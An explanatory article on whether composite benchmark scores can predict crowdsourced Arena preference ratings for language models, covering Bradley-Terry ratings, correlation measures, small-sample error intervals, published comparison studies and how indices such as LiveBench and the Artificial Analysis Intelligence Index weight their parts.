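# Predicting the quality of AI models from benchmark scores and crowdsourced user preferences

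## Benchmark scores, user votes and the idea of predicting one from the other

Two common ways to compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are benchmark scores and preference ratings. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and marks the answers by the same rule. Preference ratings come from showing people two answers and asking which they like more. The best-known source of these ratings is Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website that ranks models using millions of these votes.

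Researchers and developers have tried to compute the ratings from the test scores. They combine each model's scores in coding, mathematics and other areas into one number, then check whether that number puts models in the same order as voters do. If it did so reliably, a developer could estimate how users would rank a new model without asking any of them.

### Static benchmarks and their averages

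A static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of questions answered correctly. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluations by two properties: whether the questions are static or come from a live source, and whether the scoring relies on known correct answers or on human preference. MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems, checked by running the code) are static and have correct answers. Weekly programming contests have correct answers but fresh questions. MT-Bench has static questions and uses a language model in place of human judges. The Chatbot Arena platform uses fresh questions and human preference.

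Static tests with correct answers remain the most common kind, partly because, as Chiang and colleagues note, they are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. But they also point out that the questions are rarely open-ended, that many complex tasks have no agreed right answer, and that a fixed test can leak into the training text of later models (known as contamination), which inflates scores.

Most benchmark suites have several subtasks, each with its own score, and the way these scores are combined can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a suite has 100 coding problems and 400 knowledge questions. Model X solves 90 of the coding problems (90%) and 240 of the knowledge questions (60%), while model Y gets 70% on both. X ranks higher on the mean of the two subtask scores, 75% to 70%, but Y ranks higher on the share of all 500 questions answered correctly, 70% to 66%. Both calculations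 are correct, but coding has a weight of one half in the first and one fifth in the second. Anyone who reports "the average" has therefore chosen weights, perhaps unintentionally.

The general form is a composite score, a weighted sum:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are one model's subtask scores and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Fixed weights are chosen without a regression on preference data and are usually equal. Fitted weights are calculated, typically by a regression on the scores, to make C match a given preference rating, called the target preference, as closely as possible. A subtask's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary between models. If every model scores between 95 and 97 on a subtask, that subtask hardly affects the ranking even with a large weight.

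### What a voter does on Arena

On Arena, a user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. Chiang and colleagues deliberately supplied no prompts, in order to collect a varied set of real requests. The user votes for one answer, and the site then reveals which models they were, according to Arena's *How It Works*. A user who cannot decide can continue the conversation or, in the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, press "tie" or "both are bad".

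According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that users cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the ranking. Modes in which users pick the models themselves do not affect the leaderboard. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased, and developers have entered them under codenames.

Chiang and colleagues asked voters only to compare answers, without a marking scheme, because they thought it too difficult to hold so many people to one standard. A vote therefore records which answer won but not the reason, which might have been that it was more accurate, better laid out or just friendlier. In the data up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most voters were judging a single exchange, and 77% of conversations were in English.

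Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) that Arena had more than 82 million votes, over 10 million monthly visitors and revenue running at $100 million a year. Arena earns this money by selling evaluations to enterprises, developers and AI labs, including labs whose models it ranks. The text chat leaderboard, usually what people mean by "the Arena ranking", had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models as of 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

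### From votes to ratings

The site began much smaller. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) launched it with the post *Chatbot Arena*, which ranked nine models using 4,700 votes from about a week. They used Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After each contest the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is more surprising.

Elo suits chess players, who improve and decline. A released model mostly stays the same, and then it is a nuisance that the rating depends on the order in which the votes arrived. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call it both the benefit and the drawback of such running scores that they never converge. Arena switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and uses all the votes at once. It gives each model one number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model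 B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718… Equal strengths give one half. Only the difference between a and b matters, so one can add the same amount to every model's strength without changing any prediction, and somebody has to pin the scale down by convention.

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, to which each vote adds −log(p), where p is the probability, under those strengths, of the result that occurred. With only two models, the answer can be calculated exactly. If A wins 640 votes out of 1,000, the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.575. With hundreds of models, many pairs seldom meet, so the program compares them through the opponents they share. Chiang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the inverse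 of the chance that the site would show that pair, so that frequent pairings did not dominate the result.

Few people want to read that a model has a strength of 0.575, so Arena reports the numbers on a scale that resembles chess ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it "purely cosmetic". On that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

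where R_A and R_B are the two arena ratings. There is a small trap here. The multiplier 400 belongs with powers of 10. For strengths in the version with e, the right multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 174, and 0.575 × 174 gives a lead of 100 points. Someone who multiplied by 400 anyway would stretch the scale by a factor of 2.3.

Take a lead of 15 points. Ten to the power of −15/400 is 0.917, and 1/(1 + 0.917) is 0.52, so the higher-rated model should win about 52% of its contests with the other. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. It takes 400 points to reach 91%. (A tie can enter the calculation as half a win, so "win rate" here is looser than it sounds.)

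By these conversions, the top models on the leaderboard look rather evenly matched. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables on a Chinese news site, gives the text ranking for 16 to 22 November. Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1527 and Claude Opus 4.7 is tenth with 1501. That 26-point gap gives Gemini an expected win rate of 53.7% against Claude.

The ratings also have error margins, which narrow as votes accumulate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of ±10 points from 4,262 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6, with roughly twenty times as many votes (84,188), had a margin of ±3. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which gives the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' margins. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh that week with 1503 ±9, so its interval ran up to 1512.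 Only the top two models had intervals entirely above that, so its true rank could have been as high as third.

One assumption deserves a mention because the rest depends on it. A single number per model forces preferences into a line. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the gaps add up to 200 points and A must beat C 76% of the time. Real voters are under no obligation to behave like this, particularly if A is good at poems and C at spreadsheets. Chiang and colleagues point out that the usual error margins can still hold for large samples when the assumption fails, provided that one computes them with a robust formula. But then the rating is a summary of how a model fares across a particular mixture of opponents and prompts. (Arena also fits a version that adjusts for the style of the answers.)

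### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose a composite score and an arena rating exist for the same five models. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Composite score | Arena rating | Rank by composite | Rank by Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1470 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 1500 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 1480 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 1460 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 30 | 1340 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. To calculate it, we multiply each model's difference from the average composite (66) by its difference from the average rating (1450). These products add up to 5,200. We then divide that sum by 5,824, the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. The result is 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect rising line, 0 no linear relation and −1 a perfect falling line.

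Spearman correlation does the same with the ranks and ignores the size of the gaps. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the composite puts in the same order as the target preference. Five models make ten pairs. The composite orders eight of them correctly and gets two wrong, A against B and A against C, so its accuracy is 80%. Random guessing would average 50%, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds.

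The same table gives a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a Spearman correlation of 0.70 and a pairwise accuracy of 80%, and someone promoting a method will be tempted to cite the 0.89. That figure is high largely because model E does badly on everything. Without E, the Pearson correlation among the remaining four models falls to 0.38, the Spearman correlation to 0.40 and the pairwise accuracy to 67%. The composite is the same in both cases, and it can tell a weak model from a decent one but is poor at ordering the decent ones. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of models behind it, and people choosing between current models mostly care about the narrow range at the top.

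Pairwise accuracy also has a weakness: it counts a mistake on a pair 10 points apart as heavily as a mistake on a pair 100 points apart. A and C are 10 points apart in the table, which gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 51.4%. If both ratings had margins of ±10, we couldn't tell with any confidence from the Arena ratings which model was ahead, so it would be a bit unfair to mark the composite wrong on that pair.

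### Three things that people call quality

Much of the disagreement about benchmarks and votes comes from using one word for three different properties of a model.

Static benchmarks measure capability on set tasks, such as solving an equation or making a program pass its tests. Votes measure user preference, or which of two answers people choose. Usefulness in real work is whether someone who relies on the model ends up better off, for example with software that keeps running or a contract that holds up. This is the hardest of the three to observe, because the outcome may take months to appear and depends on the person and the workplace as much as on the model. An Arena voter usually judges an answer on reading it, before anything depends on it.

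The properties overlap, because a model that gets sums wrong will annoy users. But they can diverge, and Arena's boards for that November week give some idea of how far. On the text board, Claude Fable 5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had the same rating, 1503. On the web development board, where users compare working web pages, Fable 5.2 was first with 1824 and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten. OpenAI had no model in the text top ten and four in the web development top ten. Both boards run on votes, so these differences show only that preference depends heavily on what users ask for. A description of user preference is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

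The leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, moves further from measuring preference. 凤凰网 notes that it ranks models by percentage signals instead of Elo-style ratings, and Angelopoulos describes its purpose as measuring whether long tasks get done and how often models make things up. Fable 5.2 led there too, with a net improvement of 27.4% against 19.1% for the runner-up. The leaderboard comes closer to measuring usefulness than votes on chat answers do, but it doesn't check what came of the work in an actual workplace.

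### Why predict votes, and what the prediction needs

Votes are slow to collect. In early 2024 the average model had about 8,000 votes, which was as many as the whole site gathered in four to eight days, at 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Traffic is much higher now, and the models that joined the text board's top ten in the November week had a little over 5,000 votes each. But a score based on 5,000 votes has a margin of error of about ±9 points, and the whole top ten spans 26 points.

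User votes are also costly and public. Collecting them means running the model free of charge for strangers and waiting for the votes to come in. A developer with twenty candidate versions of a model, or a new training snapshot every day, cannot sensibly do this for all of them. A benchmark takes a fixed amount of computing, runs in private and produces a score the same day. Codenames let developers collect votes before release, but the model still has to be good enough to show people, and outsiders see its answers. For a small team whose model is not on Arena, a prediction from benchmarks may be the only available estimate of user preference.

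A developer who uses a composite score to choose the better model for users relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Benchmark scores and votes share a signal, so that models with higher scores tend to win more votes.
2. Weights learned on some models carry over to others.
3. Votes stand for quality in use.

The premises need different evidence, and supporting one does little to support the others. A signal shared by benchmark scores and user votes is the easiest to find, because a mixture of strong and weak models will nearly always produce one, as model E did in the table. It is harder to establish how much of that signal remains among models of similar strength.

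A composite can reproduce the ratings of the models used to fit its weights and still mispredict the next release, because the new model may have a different balance of skills or users may have started asking for different things. The direct test of whether the weights carry over is to leave some models out when fitting them, then predict the ratings of these held-out models. A high correlation on the models used for fitting is no substitute for this test. Fixed weights avoid fitting errors, but they may still not suit models released after the weights were chosen.

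Better statistics cannot settle whether votes reflect a model's quality in use, because that is a question about people. It matters to a company choosing a model to build its website, though not to someone who only wants to forecast a place on the leaderboard. A composite score that predicted a tie between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have been exactly right about the text leaderboard that November, but the company would still have had good reason to check the web-development leaderboard before treating the two models as equal.

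## How closely benchmark rankings match user preference rankings

Across a wide mix of models, most broad benchmarks produce roughly the same ranking as voters do. Among the top ten models in a single week, however, the error margins overlap so much that the models can hardly be ranked.

### Comparisons from 2024

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's English-only ratings, using nine models from the arena's top 30 that each had more than 10,000 votes. The Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.56 for MMLU and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six benchmarks for open models, had a weak negative correlation of −0.15. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge correlated much more strongly, at 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for Arena-Hard, though Arena-Hard has an advantage because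 its 500 prompts come from Chatbot Arena users.

Some of these figures may be based on fewer than nine models. Without ties, a Spearman correlation over nine models must be a multiple of 1/60, and the exact MT-Bench figure, 82.86%, is not. It equals 29/35, a possible value for six models.

MMLU looked better in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024), which used 20 randomly drawn models. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2. MMLU had a tau of 0.76 with the arena rating, so it ordered 88% of pairs as voters did. MT-Bench had a tau of 0.87 (about 94% of pairs), and the Open LLM Leaderboard was again last with 0.36 (68%).

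Broad benchmarks also tend to match user preferences more closely than narrow ones. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 21 benchmarks and found that 10 of the 13 with general subject matter correlated above 0.5 with the arena rating, compared with 1 of the 8 devoted to a single domain, such as mathematics or coding. The categories are rough: the researchers acknowledge that two of the "general" benchmarks cover less ground than many of the specialised ones. The scores also came from public leaderboards, so the number of models behind each correlation varies. Still, the difference is large, and it makes sense if voters ask about many subjects.

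Individual models can rank very differently on a benchmark and in user votes even when the two correlate well overall. Scores on *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark whose questions have checkable answers, followed the same general trend as Chatbot Arena ratings, but Google's Gemini 1.5 models did noticeably better with Arena voters than on LiveBench.

### Newer figures

In the largest recent comparison, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.66, over 106 models, between a benchmark index and the mean score of each model's answers to real users' questions on Arena. The index is the July 2025 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of seven benchmarks. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the answers by rating each for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The correlation therefore doesn't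 measure how well benchmarks agree with user votes.

In the paper's appendix, Fradkin and colleagues used 115,396 English-language votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate the strengths of 105 models, much as Arena does. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's strength from its score on the index, how much text it can take in at once, and whether it is a reasoning model. The regression accounted for 58% of the variance in strength (R² = 0.58). The square root of R², 0.76, is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Nearly all of the predictive power comes from the index, because the other two coefficients are small relative to their standard errors.

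Models that scored ten index points higher were, on average, 0.25 higher in strength, which equals 43 points on Arena's scale or an expected win rate of 56% against the lower-scoring model. When the researchers also accounted for the accuracy and style of individual answers, this difference fell to 0.11 and the R² fell to 0.40. This is consistent with high-scoring models winning votes partly because their answers are more accurate and better formatted.

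How a benchmark scores answers can also affect how closely its ranking matches user preferences. *Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) gave 31 models 1,000 questions each from three multiple-choice benchmarks and compared ordinary accuracy with six scoring schemes from education research. "Answer until correct" usually matched Arena's ranking best. Under this scheme, a model that picks a wrong option is told so and tries again. On a question with four options, it gets 1 point for answering correctly on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth. For a subset of the models on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the correlation with Arena was 0.79 for ordinary accuracy and 0.86 for answer until correct. A variant in which the model reviews its own first answer reached 0.89.

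The study also compared Arena's rankings for different types of query. Answer-until-correct scoring had a larger advantage over ordinary accuracy for mathematics and expert questions than for creative writing. This is to be expected, since a science quiz is unlikely to predict much about how well a model writes stories, however the quiz is marked. I would not rely on the gap between 0.79 and 0.86, though, because it is based on only about twenty models.

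AI-judged benchmarks no longer match Arena as well as the 2024 figures suggest. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses the Arena-Hard method, in which an AI judge compares every model's answers with those of one fixed "anchor" model. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.48 with Arena's text leaderboard, which means they agreed on 74% of pairs. Tau varied somewhat with the anchor and was 0.51 with Gemma 3 27B and 0.43 with Athene V2 Chat. The models and the judge differ from those of 2024, so the fall has no single obvious cause.

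In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark scores with user preferences for brand-new models. In October, ten AI agents had each trained a chat assistant from the same base model. The researchers ran 20 benchmarks on these assistants and collected 795 usable votes on their own small voting site, modelled on Arena. They rescaled the benchmark scores so that the base model scored 0 and the base model developer's own assistant scored 100, then took each assistant's median over 12 benchmarks. This median had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the human rating.

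Individual benchmarks varied widely in how closely they matched user preferences. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench (a chat benchmark with an AI judge), 0.85 for Arena-Hard and 0.77 for GPQA. It was 0.10 for AIME and −0.30 for HMMT, two mathematics competitions, and voters ranked the assistant with the best AIME score eighth of ten. These competitions have only 30 and 33 problems, so noisy scores may partly explain the low correlations.

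Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its assistant and three more days of training. Eight of the ten assistants gained on the maker's version in the style-adjusted human rating, but the changes in benchmark score and human rating had a correlation of −0.19. This result shows no sign of a positive relation, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate one. This kind of change matters to a developer choosing between two versions of one model.

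### Why most benchmarks correlate with votes at all

Scores on an exam in law and chemistry can predict how users vote on chat answers because models differ mainly in general capability. A model that is better at one task tends to be better at most others.

Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how much benchmark scores vary together. From a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, they find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Ruan and colleagues that this component accounts for around 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. For example, if six benchmarks are rescaled to have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of r, the first component accounts for (1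 + 5r)/6 of the variance, so 80% requires an r of 0.76.

In a dataset of 38 open models, Pimpale and colleagues found an R² of 0.74 between Arena ratings and the first component, a correlation of 0.86. A typical benchmark in the six-benchmark example correlates with the first component at √0.8, or 0.89. If it had nothing else in common with Arena votes, its correlation with Arena ratings would be 0.89 × 0.86, or 0.77. Chat benchmarks can correlate more strongly because they also resemble what Arena users ask. A specialised test can correlate much more weakly, since a developer can train a model for competition mathematics without making it better at conversation.

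Arena ratings can also predict benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues used data from older models to predict the benchmark scores of newer ones. Predictions from the arena rating had a typical error of 8.0 percentage points, not much worse than the 6.8 points for predictions from the other benchmarks.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an obvious possible cause of the general factor. For leading models, both the arena rating and the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² of at least 0.91. That figure overstates the strength of the relation, because a model counted as leading only if no model with less compute had scored higher. Scores selected this way cannot fall as compute increases, and a rising series usually fits a straight line fairly well. The researchers also tried to forecast benchmark scores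 from compute by way of the arena rating, but the typical error was 19.7 points, the largest of the six methods they tried.

Compute can't fully explain the correlation between benchmark results and user votes either. The ten assistants in *RSI Arena* shared a base model, so they had the same size and initial training, yet the correlation was still 0.73. They differed in how well the agents had turned that base model into an assistant, which evidently affects both benchmark scores and votes.

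### How much a handful of models can tell

Many of these correlations come from about ten models, and that leaves a great deal to chance. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

z has a nearly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.9 and n = 10, z is 1.472 and the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.731 to 2.213. Converting back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval for r of 0.62 to 0.98. A correlation of 0.9 from ten models is therefore compatible with anything from a mediocre match to a near-perfect one. With 30 models, the interval would be 0.80 to 0.95.

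The table applies the formula to some of the published figures. It includes *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which compared a benchmark for audio models with users' overall satisfaction and had human data on only seven models.

| Source | Year | What it compares with human preference | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | GPQA | 9 | 0.37 | −0.39 to 0.83 |
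| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | MMLU | 9 | 0.56 | −0.16 to 0.89 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | Arena-Hard | 9 | 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | 2025 | First principal component | 38 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| *Putting HUMANS first* | 2026 | Audio benchmark | 7 | 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| Fradkin and colleagues | 2026 | Index plus two model attributes | 105 | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | AIME | 10 | 0.10 | −0.57 to 0.69 |
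| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | Median benchmark progress | 10 | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | WildBench | 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 |

The intervals are approximate, and probably too narrow. Fisher's formula is for Pearson correlations and several of these are Spearman. It also assumes independent models, whereas leaderboards are full of siblings from the same few companies. Even so, the table shows that the 2024 figures for MMLU and GPQA are compatible with no relation at all, while WildBench's 0.95 is hard to put down to luck, at least for those ten models. (Anyone who tries 20 benchmarks and reports the best will also find a high number sooner or later.)

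Perlitz and colleagues raised the same concern after an experiment in which they drew many different subsets of models and recomputed the agreement between benchmarks for each. With few models, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25, and the agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench alone ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They advise using at least ten models, preferably more, sampled at random from the whole range of quality, and comparing a new benchmark with an aggregate of several established ones. Together with a change in how to judge whether a correlation is high, these steps cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10. They released the procedure as a software package, BenchBench.

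They call a correlation "high" if a benchmark's agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This relative rule is sensible for checking whether a new benchmark resembles its peers, but it is less useful for predicting votes, because a benchmark could pass just by being no worse than the rest.

A comparison of rankings should include at least ten models, and preferably more. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) followed this advice in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, using 15 models to compare tests of persuasiveness. With that many models, they put the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. A correlation of 0.5 between two unrelated rankings would therefore not be very unusual, even with 15 models.

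### Wide and narrow ranges of models

More models do not help if they cover the wrong range. The invented table showed how far a correlation can fall when one weak model drops out, and a formula gives the size of the effect in general. It assumes that the arena rating equals a straight-line function of the benchmark score plus an error of constant size. When the standard deviation of the scores falls to a fraction u of its original value, the correlation falls from r to

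ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Starting from 0.86, halving the spread of scores lowers the correlation to 0.64, and quartering it lowers it to 0.39.

Perlitz and colleagues observed this effect. Benchmarks agreed less on sets of models with neighbouring ranks than on random sets of the same size, particularly when the sets were small, and they almost never agreed on the top three. The effect may also explain why MMLU rankings matched user preferences so much less closely in the study by Zhao and colleagues, whose nine models all came from Arena's top 30, than they did for the 20 random models.

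We can roughly estimate the error from the regression by Fradkin and colleagues. The index has a standard deviation of 14 points across their models, which corresponds to 0.35 of strength. Since the correlation is 0.76, the standard deviation of the strengths must be about 0.35/0.76, or 0.46. The part of strength that the regression leaves unexplained then has a standard deviation of 0.46 × √(1 − 0.76²), or 0.30, which is about 52 points on Arena's scale. An index like this one can distinguish a model rated 1300 from one rated 1500 with some confidence, but it is unlikely to reliably distinguish a model rated 1495 from one rated 1505.

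### Ties, and measures that allow for them

Differences of that size are now normal at the top. In the table 凤凰网 published for 31 August to 6 September 2026, the top ten models on the text leaderboard scored from 1507 (Claude Fable 5) to 1492 (Muse Spark 1.1), a range of 15 points, with error margins from ±3 to ±11.

These margins limit how well any benchmark can appear to predict user preference. The ten ratings have a variance of about 30. If the margins are 95% intervals, the average error variance is about 11, leaving about 19 for real differences between the models. Even a perfect predictor of user preference would then have an expected correlation of only about √(19/30), or 0.8, with the published ratings. Benchmark rankings can also be imprecise. In *Check The Scoreboard*, 23 of the 31 models scored between 95% and 98.1% on ARC, so a few more right or wrong answers could rearrange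 most of the ranking.

*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, an April 2024 post on Arena-Hard by LMSYS, the organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, proposes two measures that take this uncertainty into account. Separability is the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement is an average score over the pairs that Arena separates. A benchmark gets +1 for each of these pairs that it separates in the same order as Arena, −1 for each that it separates in the opposite order, and 0 for each that it does not separate. If Arena separates eight pairs, and a benchmark puts four in the same order, puts one in the opposite order and does not separate the other three, its agreement is (4 − 1)/8, or 37.5%.

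LMSYS applied these measures and the Brier score to 20 models. To calculate the Brier score, they converted each benchmark's scores into probabilities that one model beats another, then averaged the squared differences between those probabilities and the outcomes according to Arena. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation | Agreement | Separability | Brier score |
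|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 94.1% | 89.1% | 87.4% | 0.07 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 90.8% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 0.11 |
| MT-Bench | 91.3% | 26.1% | 22.6% | 0.09 |

The three benchmarks have almost equal Spearman correlations, but MT-Bench's agreement is less than a third of the others'. This gap can be explained by how few pairs of models MT-Bench separates, even if it orders those pairs correctly. Twenty models make 190 pairs, of which MT-Bench separated about 43 and Arena about 163. If all 43 matched Arena's order, agreement would be 43/163, or 26.4%, almost exactly the reported figure. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, too few to separate most models. The Brier score penalises a benchmark less for failing to separate models, and it places MT-Bench ahead of AlpacaEval.

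The choice of AI judge mattered more than any of this. On the same prompts, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge lowered Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation from 94% to 77% and its agreement from 89% to 67%.

In April 2024, Arena separated 85.8% of the pairs among those 20 models, which ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2. Among the top ten models of September 2026, only 8 of the 45 pairs (18%) have intervals that do not overlap or touch. Agreement for that top ten would be calculated from those eight pairs alone. For most of the other 37, the best forecast based on a benchmark would be close to a 50% chance that users prefer one model to the other.

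## Composite scores with weights chosen in advance

Four ways of building a composite score without voting data count as using fixed weights. A developer can give every category the same weight, set the weights by judgment, estimate a common scale from the scores themselves, or base the mix on questions that people really ask.

### Equal weights for every category

*LiveBench* has 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, grouped into six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. It averages a model's question scores within each task, then the tasks within each category, then the six categories, so each category counts for a sixth of the total however many questions it has. Each of the two coding tasks counts for a twelfth, and each of the four instruction-following tasks for a twenty-fourth. The overall score had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot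 Arena across the models that appeared on both.

An equally weighted average treats the six categories as equally important to whatever the score is supposed to track. The table shows how changing the weights affects the averages of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) and OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. The category scores are from LiveBench, and the last row shows the average with double weight on mathematics and reasoning.

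| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60.8 | 48.1 |
| Data analysis | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Instruction following | 68.0 | 65.4 |
| Language | 53.2 | 40.9 |
| Mathematics | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| Reasoning | 57.2 | 72.3 |
| Average with equal weights | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| Average with mathematics and reasoning doubled | 57.5 | 58.9 |

Claude leads by 1.5 points with equal weights and trails by 1.5 when mathematics and reasoning count double. The order flips once those two categories count 1.44 times as much as the others, which raises their weights from 16.7% to 21% each. It would be hard to justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

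The same change would have little effect across a wide range of models. In the earlier example of six equally variable scores that all correlate with each other at 0.76, a composite with equal weights would correlate at 0.997 with one that doubles the weights of two scores. So a sensible change of weights usually has little effect on the overall correlation with Arena, but it can easily change which of two close competitors ranks higher.

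Categories with equal weights don't influence a composite score equally if scores vary more in some categories than in others. Among LiveBench's top 15 models, language scores ranged over 35 points and instruction-following scores over only 15. Rescaling each category to the same standard deviation can correct for this, but the standard deviation depends on which models are in the table, so adding a model could reverse the order of two others whose scores hadn't changed.

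### Weights set by judgment

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, sets the weight of each part of its Intelligence Index itself. The table shows the weights in version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, from the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The descriptions are condensed from its *AI Model Evaluations*.

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
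| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects that end in spreadsheets, slides or memos | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex jobs in a command-line terminal | 10% |
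| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall (10%) and not making answers up (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 10% |

Each category makes up a quarter of the total, but individual questions carry very different weights. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, yet both contribute 15%, so one Briefcase task counts as much as 33 Omniscience questions. Each of the 40 CritPt problems is worth a quarter of a point on the index.

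Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which in early November scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general knowledge. The mean of the four is 26.05, and the official composite score was 26.0. The two don't always match this closely, because Artificial Analysis freezes one of the inputs when it first adds a model, while the value shown on its public page can still change.

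The weights have changed often. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 as a shift towards agentic work, with the largest single weight (20%) on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from real occupations. The category weights were 34% for agents (since renamed knowledge work), 24% for coding, 24% for science and 18% for general. In October, the company returned to weighting the four categories equally and dropped GDPval-AA from the index. If we apply the June category weights to Mistral Large 4's scores, ignoring the changes in what each category contains, its total rises from 26.0 to 27.2. For comparison, one point separated Claude Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5 in June.

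There are good reasons for such revisions. For example, Artificial Analysis removed one evaluation in June because the leading models had all become too good at it to be distinguished by their scores. But a correlation between the index and user votes applies only to the version of the index used to calculate it. Fradkin and colleagues used the July 2025 version, and Artificial Analysis has since removed all seven benchmarks in that version, although HLE-Diamond is a revised selection from one of them.

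The index isn't entirely free of preference judgments. AA-Briefcase combines pass-or-fail checks with pairwise comparisons, in which an AI judge picks the submission with the better analysis or presentation. Artificial Analysis turns all of this into an Elo rating and then into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

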